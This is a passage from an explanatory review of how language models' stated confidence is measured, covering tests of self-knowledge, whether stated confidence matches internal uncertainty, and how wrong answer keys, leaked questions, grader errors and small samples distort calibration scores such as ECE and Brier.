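$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{cov}(c_A-c_B,\;y_A-y_B) ={}& \operatorname{cov}(c_A,y_A)+\operatorname{cov}(c_B,y_B)\\ &-\operatorname{cov}(c_A,y_B)-\operatorname{cov}(c_B,y_A).\end{aligned}$$

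The first line on the right measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the second line subtracts how well it predicts the other model's results. If Claude's confidence predicts Gemini's results as well as it predicts Claude's, and vice versa, the total is zero. Moran and Whiting used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which works the same way on a scale from −1 to 1.

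The average tau was only 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems. To see how large tau could have been, the researchers kept each model's confidence and results together but shuffled the questions between models. Shuffling removes the second line of the formula, because one model's confidence can no longer predict the other's results. The real values were well below the shuffled ones, except on MATH. Most of what the models' confidence predicted was therefore common to all of them, such as which questions are hard for language models in general.

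The small remaining effect also disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, again except on MATH. There, it came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning models had often tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they say requires a model to judge its abilities without using them. But attempting the problem is still a good way to get a reliable confidence estimate, if that is all someone wants.

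### How strong is the evidence against self-knowledge?

The yes-or-no format discards degrees of confidence. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure may both answer yes, and the comparison treats them as equally confident. Each model also gave only one reply per question, mostly before attempting an answer, so the main result doesn't cover percentages stated after the answer, which most calibration tests use.

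The questions also had flaws. The general-knowledge set came from SQuAD, where each question accompanied a Wikipedia passage. Without the passage, some questions are probably ambiguous, and a model can't predict its success on a question whose meaning it has to guess. The analysis also seems to contain a small error, since it reports 1,015 disputed questions from a sample of 1,000.

In a second experiment, Moran and Whiting went beyond a single reply. They asked one or two representative models per benchmark about each question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a measure of confidence. The table compares the AUROC of this measure with that of two other predictors, for five of the seven cases they tested. The first is the average confidence of all the models. The second is a simple statistical classifier that counts features of the question and of the reasoning given with the model's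 confidence, such as hedging words and length.

| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | All models' average | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Contract law | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |

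The group average usually beats the model's own confidence, but this would be likely even if each model had some private knowledge, because averaging many judgements reduces noise. The classifier also has an advantage, because the researchers trained it on marked answers. A version that saw only the question reached 0.662 on contract law, which suggests that it was partly using the shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe.

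Comparing one model with just one other is a fairer test. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each of them would get right. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. This may have been because Qwen knew more of the answers, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the model's response, and again found little sign of special self-knowledge.

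Research on models' knowledge of their own behaviour is more divided than research on their factual confidence. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of another model's past behaviour predicted that behaviour better than the model could from the same record. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict it more than explanations by other models do, even when those models are stronger. Models may have some private access to how they make a choice and still be poor at judging whether they know a fact. Moran and Whiting's result is reasonable evidence that quick yes-or-no judgements contain little self-knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of stated percentages.

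To test percentages in the same way, a question set needs many questions on which models of similar overall accuracy get different results. If two models get the same result on 900 of 1,000 questions, only the other 100 can show whether either model's confidence reflects its own strengths. The set also has to be fixed in advance and self-contained, so that every model faces the same task.

### Do the words match the model's internal uncertainty?

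The last approach tests whether a model's stated confidence is faithful, meaning that the model sounds as sure as its internal signals suggest, regardless of whether its answers are right. A model that has thoroughly absorbed a misconception may be wrong with high internal confidence and sound certain, so its stated confidence is faithful but not calibrated. The model in the first section that always stated 55% could be calibrated, but it would not be faithful because its stated confidence would stay the same when its internal confidence changed.

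Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied this to seven models and five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, science and law. They divided each model's written reasoning into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive each step sounds, from 0 to 1. They estimated the model's internal confidence at the same step, also from 0 to 1, in three ways:

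- from the probabilities of the possible next tokens
- from a combination of token probabilities and the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while writing), carried forward from step to step
- by restarting the model from the same point ten times and counting how often it continued consistently with the original step

With decisiveness $D$ and internal confidence $C$, the faithfulness of a step is

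$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

If a step sounds nearly certain ($D = 0.95$) but only six of the ten continuations agree with it ($C = 0.6$), its faithfulness is 0.65. Gani and colleagues then average over the range of internal confidence that the model uses.

The two models in the main comparison, QwQ-32B and a small version of DeepSeek R1, averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, which the researchers call moderate. But the three estimates of internal confidence often disagreed about the same text. Across whole answers, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the restarting estimate. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model's tone follows its confidence fairly well using the first estimate, or that the two are almost unrelated using the second.

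Reasoning training worsened the match between stated confidence and internal confidence, which is estimated here from token probabilities. The table compares ordinary chat models with reasoning versions built from the same base models, on graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
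| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The reasoning version of Llama sounds much more hesitant, although its internal confidence rose slightly. Qwen's internal confidence fell, but far less than the confidence it expressed. The training examples came from DeepSeek R1, and the models seem to have picked up its self-questioning as a writing style. Prompts that encourage honest expressions of confidence had helped ordinary chat models in earlier research, but they barely changed faithfulness here.

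The faithfulness score can be high even when a model's tone never changes. If the model's internal confidence stays between 0.65 and 0.85 and its tone is always 0.75, every step scores at least 0.90. The correlations are better evidence of whether tone follows internal confidence. The confidence scale is also partly arbitrary. To turn token probabilities into a number from 0 to 1, the researchers divide a raw score by eight and cap the result at 1. Dividing by ten would turn a confidence of 0.80 into 0.64 and change the faithfulness score without any change in the model. Nobody knows which of the three estimates, if any, is the model's real confidence.

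This test doesn't need an answer key, so it could use questions whose answers nobody knows. But it needs questions that produce a wide range of internal confidence, because if the model is nearly certain of every answer, the test can't show whether its stated confidence falls when its internal confidence does. Short factual questions would be simpler to use than ones that require long reasoning, because each answer is a single claim and repeated sampling shows directly how often the model gives it. Researchers could then compare that frequency with the stated percentage on each question, not just on average.

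## How do wrong answer keys, leaked questions and small samples distort the result?

Errors in the answer key can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If the questions were in its training data, an overconfident model can look calibrated. On a small question set, either result can occur by chance.

### How wrong keys look like overconfidence

Suppose 3% of a set's reference answers are wrong. A model that answers 99% of the questions correctly and states 99% confidence then scores about 96% and looks overconfident by three points. In 1,000 answers, it makes about 10 real mistakes, and about 30 correct answers are marked wrong because of faulty keys, so about three-quarters of its apparent errors are correct answers. Its Brier score rises from 0.010 to 0.039.

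The effect is smaller at lower confidence. Let $e$ be the share of keys that are wrong, $p$ the confidence of a calibrated model, and $m$ its chance of giving the same wrong answer as a faulty key. Then

$$\text{apparent overconfidence} = p - \bigl[(1-e)p + em\bigr] = e(p-m).$$

With 3% of keys wrong and $m = 0$, this is about 3 points at 99% confidence but 0.9 points at 30%. If a key repeats a popular mistake, $m$ can be well above zero for a model that has learned the same mistake. That model gets credit for its wrong answer, while a better-informed model is marked wrong for the correct one.

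Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. The best score Epoch AI lists for SimpleQA Verified is 94%. If 2% of the keys in that set were still wrong, they would account for about a third of the best model's remaining errors.

### Why filtering concentrates wrong keys

Take 10,000 candidate questions, 100 of which have wrong keys. A model that is right on 80% of the other 9,900 appears to fail on 2,080 questions: 1,980 that it really gets wrong and the 100 with wrong keys. If the builder keeps only these, wrong keys rise from 1% of the set to nearly 5%. (This comes on top of the selection effect, which can make a calibrated model look overconfident even if every key is right.)

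A better filtering model makes the problem worse:

| Filtering model is right on | Questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,080 | 5% |
| 95% | 595 | 17% |
| 99% | 199 | 50% |

The 100 questions with wrong keys remain every time, while the number of hard ones shrinks. It therefore makes sense to check the keys after filtering, when there are fewer questions and a larger share of them are faulty.

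An easy way to find keys that may be wrong is to look for questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key. Correcting only those keys can raise the models' scores but not lower them, so a fair check also includes a random sample of answers marked right, since some of them may match a wrong key.

### Partial and hedged answers

Even with a perfect key, someone has to decide what counts as a match. Haas and colleagues include examples in their grading instructions, such as these replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children (shortened here):

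| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| Malia | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted |
| One may be called James | Incorrect |

The second and third replies contain the same correct name. If a calibration test leaves out unattempted questions, the second reply counts as an error and the third is excluded, so a difference in wording changes the measured accuracy.

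AA-Omniscience grades some answers as partially correct, which works well for its net score but is awkward for calibration, where each outcome has to be 1 or 0. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of 100 answers, and the grader marks 65 correct, 10 partially correct and 25 incorrect. The model is overconfident by five points if partially correct answers count as wrong, underconfident by five points if they count as right, and underconfident by about two points if they are left out.

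The instructions can also contradict themselves. Jackson and colleagues require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the key, so "100.2 million" is correct when the key is 100 million. But in one of their examples, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key is 28 million, because it is too detailed. In another, a height of 1.75 meters passes when the key is 1.73, although the last digit differs. It is unclear how the grader resolves these conflicts.

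Numerical answers seem to cause a sizable share of grading errors. When Haas and colleagues accepted a range of values for each numerical answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose by 1.9 points on 1,073 questions, or roughly 20 answers. Only about 200 of the questions had numerical answers, so the earlier grading rule had probably rejected a reasonable answer to about one in ten of them.

### How a grader's mistakes change measured calibration

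Suppose a grader marks a share $u$ of right answers wrong and a share $v$ of wrong answers right. If the model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-u) + (1-a)v.$$

If a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, a group of answers that is 95% right scores 90.5%, and a group that is 20% right scores 23%. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 4.5 points on the first group and underconfident by 3 points on the second. On a very hard set, where most answers are wrong, a lenient grader can hide some overconfidence.

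Measured error rates for automatic graders vary with the task. The judges in HalluLens and AbstentionBench, both from 2025, disagreed with people about 5% and 12% of the time, but their task was harder than comparing a name with a key. In the third-trainer check by Wei and colleagues, which used short factual answers, the grader wrongly rejected 15 of about 959 answers that matched the key, or 1.6%. That figure is only a rough guide because people wrote those answers, and models often write longer ones that are harder to grade. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human marks better than three other models did, but they don't give its error rate.

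A grader's average error rate doesn't show whether its errors favor some models. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a statistical method for comparing automatic graders with people, which estimates whether a grader is biased towards particular models and whether disagreements over an item are random or systematic. Random errors affect all models in much the same way, but a grader biased towards one company's style of answer could make only that company's models look better calibrated.

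Haas and colleagues graded each answer ten times, which reveals inconsistent grading but would not detect a mistake the grader made all ten times.

### What leaks do to confidence

A test question has leaked if the model's training text contained it along with its reference answer. The model can then answer that question without being able to answer similar ones. Training text that only contains the relevant fact, such as text about Michio Sugeno's award, isn't a leak, because a factual set is supposed to test facts that were in the training text.

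For example, suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer but gets only 60% of new questions right. If it has memorized the answers to three-quarters of a test, it gets 75% + 0.25 × 60% = 90% of the test right, so its ECE is zero even though it is overconfident by 30 points on new questions. If it stated 60% throughout, the leak would instead make it look underconfident by 30 points, although its confidence would be right for new questions.

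Search creates a similar problem, because a model that can search the web might find a published copy of the test.

Builders defend against leaks mainly by keeping questions private, replacing old questions, and asking about events that happened after training. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check the answer keys. Replacing questions limits how long a leak is useful, but a new batch may be easier or harder than the old one, so a change in calibration may come from the questions rather than the model. Keeping some old questions in the new set would help separate the two.

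Removing easy questions doesn't reliably remove leaked ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the current version of AA-Omniscience, half as many as in the original. Some of the easy questions that Artificial Analysis removed may have leaked, but others were probably just well known. A leaked question that only one developer's models had memorized could still be in the set.

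### Do public and private questions give the same scores?

Jackson and colleagues published 10% of the original AA-Omniscience questions and kept the rest private. For the version launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average.

This is good evidence that the public questions haven't given models in general a large advantage. The average difference matters as much as the correlation, because a ten-point gain for every model on the public questions would not change the correlation.

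The correlation of 0.991 doesn't rule out a leak that helped only a few models. If the 86 net scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a typical model's two scores could still differ by three or four points. One model could have gained somewhat more than that from a leak without standing out.

The way the public questions were chosen may also explain some of the agreement. For the original version, the researchers chose public questions on which models' results closely matched their results on the full set. If they did this again for the new version, using models that had already seen the public questions, the selection could have hidden a leak. Comparing models trained before and after the publication date would be more convincing, provided the public questions stayed the same.

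The comparison also cannot detect a leak that affected both sets equally. Companies that run models on their own servers receive the private questions during testing, so secrecy depends partly on how those companies handle the questions. Finally, the comparison uses net scores, which are weak evidence of whether a model's stated percentages are right.

### Questions about the future

A model can't have memorized the answer to a question about something that hasn't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an automatically generated and regularly updated set of 1,000 such questions, and compares models with expert forecasters and the general public on a random 200 of them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that many of the questions come from public forecasting sites such as Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus, and argues that some, such as those about chess players'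 ratings, have little practical relevance.

ForecastBench mainly tests forecasting accuracy, while KalshiBench was designed to test calibration. KalshiBench's questions come from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on future events. The questions closed after 1 October 2025, later than the training cutoff of any model tested. The KalshiBench paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, reports ECEs from 0.120 to 0.395 and concludes that all five models are overconfident.

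Most of the larger figures come from a misunderstanding of what the percentage meant. The prompt required a yes-or-no answer, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. But models were also told that if they were 70% confident, they should be right about 70% of the time, which suggests the more usual meaning, confidence in the answer given.

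GPT-5.2 evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, since it answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. The paper nonetheless treats the model's numbers as probabilities of "yes" and compares them with the share of questions that turned out "yes". The numbers averaged 80%, while about 40% of the questions turned out "yes", which accounts for GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395.

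| Model | Answered "yes" | Gave 50% or more | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | +9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | +16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | +12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | +14.8 points |

The last column uses the paper's average confidences, which count a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". It is a fairer estimate of overconfidence and puts GPT-5.2 close to Qwen and Kimi. Claude's ECE is much lower partly because it usually followed the instruction. The Brier scores have the same flaw, so the finding that four of the five models did worse than a constant forecast of 40% is doubtful too.

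The paper's claim that extra reasoning worsens calibration is also weak, because the paper has no result for GPT-5.2 with less reasoning. The three models it describes as reasoning-enhanced do have the largest gaps in the last column, but models from different companies differ in many other ways.

Even when scored correctly, questions about future events test only judgment about uncertain events, and a model that forecasts elections sensibly may still be overconfident about the date of an album's gold certification. The questions also expire. KalshiBench's questions and outcomes are now public, so a model trained in 2026 could have learned the answers. ForecastBench avoids this by adding new questions, but nobody can score a forecast until the event has happened.

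### How many answers are enough?

If a model gets a share $a$ of $n$ answers right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 50 answers and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. A model that states 80% confidence and gets 70% of 50 answers right may therefore be perfectly calibrated. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 250 answers, and to two points about 1,500. These counts are for each confidence level tested, not for the whole question set.

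On KalshiBench's 300 questions, the margin of error for Claude's overall accuracy is about five points, so its 4.5-point overconfidence could be due to chance. Claude's highest-confidence group has only 20 forecasts. Their average probability was 94.6%, but only 14 of the 20 events (70%) happened. The Wilson interval, which works better than the formula above for small groups, runs from 48% to 85%, so Claude was probably overconfident in this group, by anywhere from about 9 to 46 points. The Wilson interval is also useful when every answer is right. For 20 right answers out of 20, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

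Both intervals assume that the answers are independent. A set of 100 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, or 20 questions asked five times each, provides less information than 100 unrelated questions. The usual solution is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws a new sample from the set, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. Each draw must keep related questions and repeated answers together. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the interval.

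Running a model repeatedly on the same questions doesn't show how much its score would change with a different sample of questions. Jackson and colleagues ran each model through AA-Omniscience once, because scores barely changed when they ran a sample of models ten times. A different set of questions could change the scores more. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error for Claude Fable 5.1's net score is about three points, so Claude Opus 5.5's two-point lead could be luck. The best way to check is to calculate the difference between the two models' scores on each question and bootstrap those differences, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions.

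### Why ECE is too high on small sets

ECE ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance errors add up instead of canceling. If a calibrated model gives ten answers with 80% confidence each, it gets exactly eight right only 30% of the time, and any other result adds to its ECE.

Small samples inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.07. With 2,000 answers, the average falls to about 0.02. The human tester's ECE on ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions, was 0.053, and much of that may be noise. This bias also makes it unfair to compare ECEs from sets of very different sizes.

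The choice of bins also affects ECE. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 82% confidence and gets 92 right, then gives another 100 with 88% confidence and gets 78 right. A single bin from 80% to 90% has average confidence and accuracy of 85%, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% raises ECE to 0.10. But narrower bins hold fewer answers, so the accuracy measured in each bin is noisier. For the calibrated model with 200 answers, going from 10 bins to 20 raises the average ECE from 0.07 to 0.10.

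Putting an equal number of answers in each bin avoids nearly empty bins. Wei and colleagues used 30 such bins when they measured confidence by repeated sampling on SimpleQA, which puts about 144 questions in each. Some of KalshiBench's equal-width bins contain only one or two forecasts.

A simulation can show how much of an ECE is noise. A program keeps the model's stated confidences and marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of ECEs a calibrated model would get with the same confidences and bins. If the real ECE lies inside that range, the test hasn't shown miscalibration. The bootstrap is less suitable for ECE because resampling adds more noise, which pushes the scores up further. It works well for the signed gap and the Brier score.

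### What a published set should report

- The share of wrong keys in a random sample of the finished set, with an interval. For a filtered set, an error rate from before filtering is not enough.
- How often the grader rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones, checked on replies from each model tested.
- The rule for partial, hedged and unattempted answers, and how much the result changes under another reasonable rule.
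- The exact prompt, including whether the percentage refers to the answer given or to a particular outcome such as "yes".
- When the questions became public, how many remain private, and each model's score on both kinds.
- The number of answers, average confidence and accuracy in each bin, with an interval for the accuracy.
- The signed gap and Brier score with intervals, and ECE next to the range that a calibrated model would get.
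- The confidence and mark for every answer. Builders can publish these even for private questions, without the text, so that other people can try different bins and scores.
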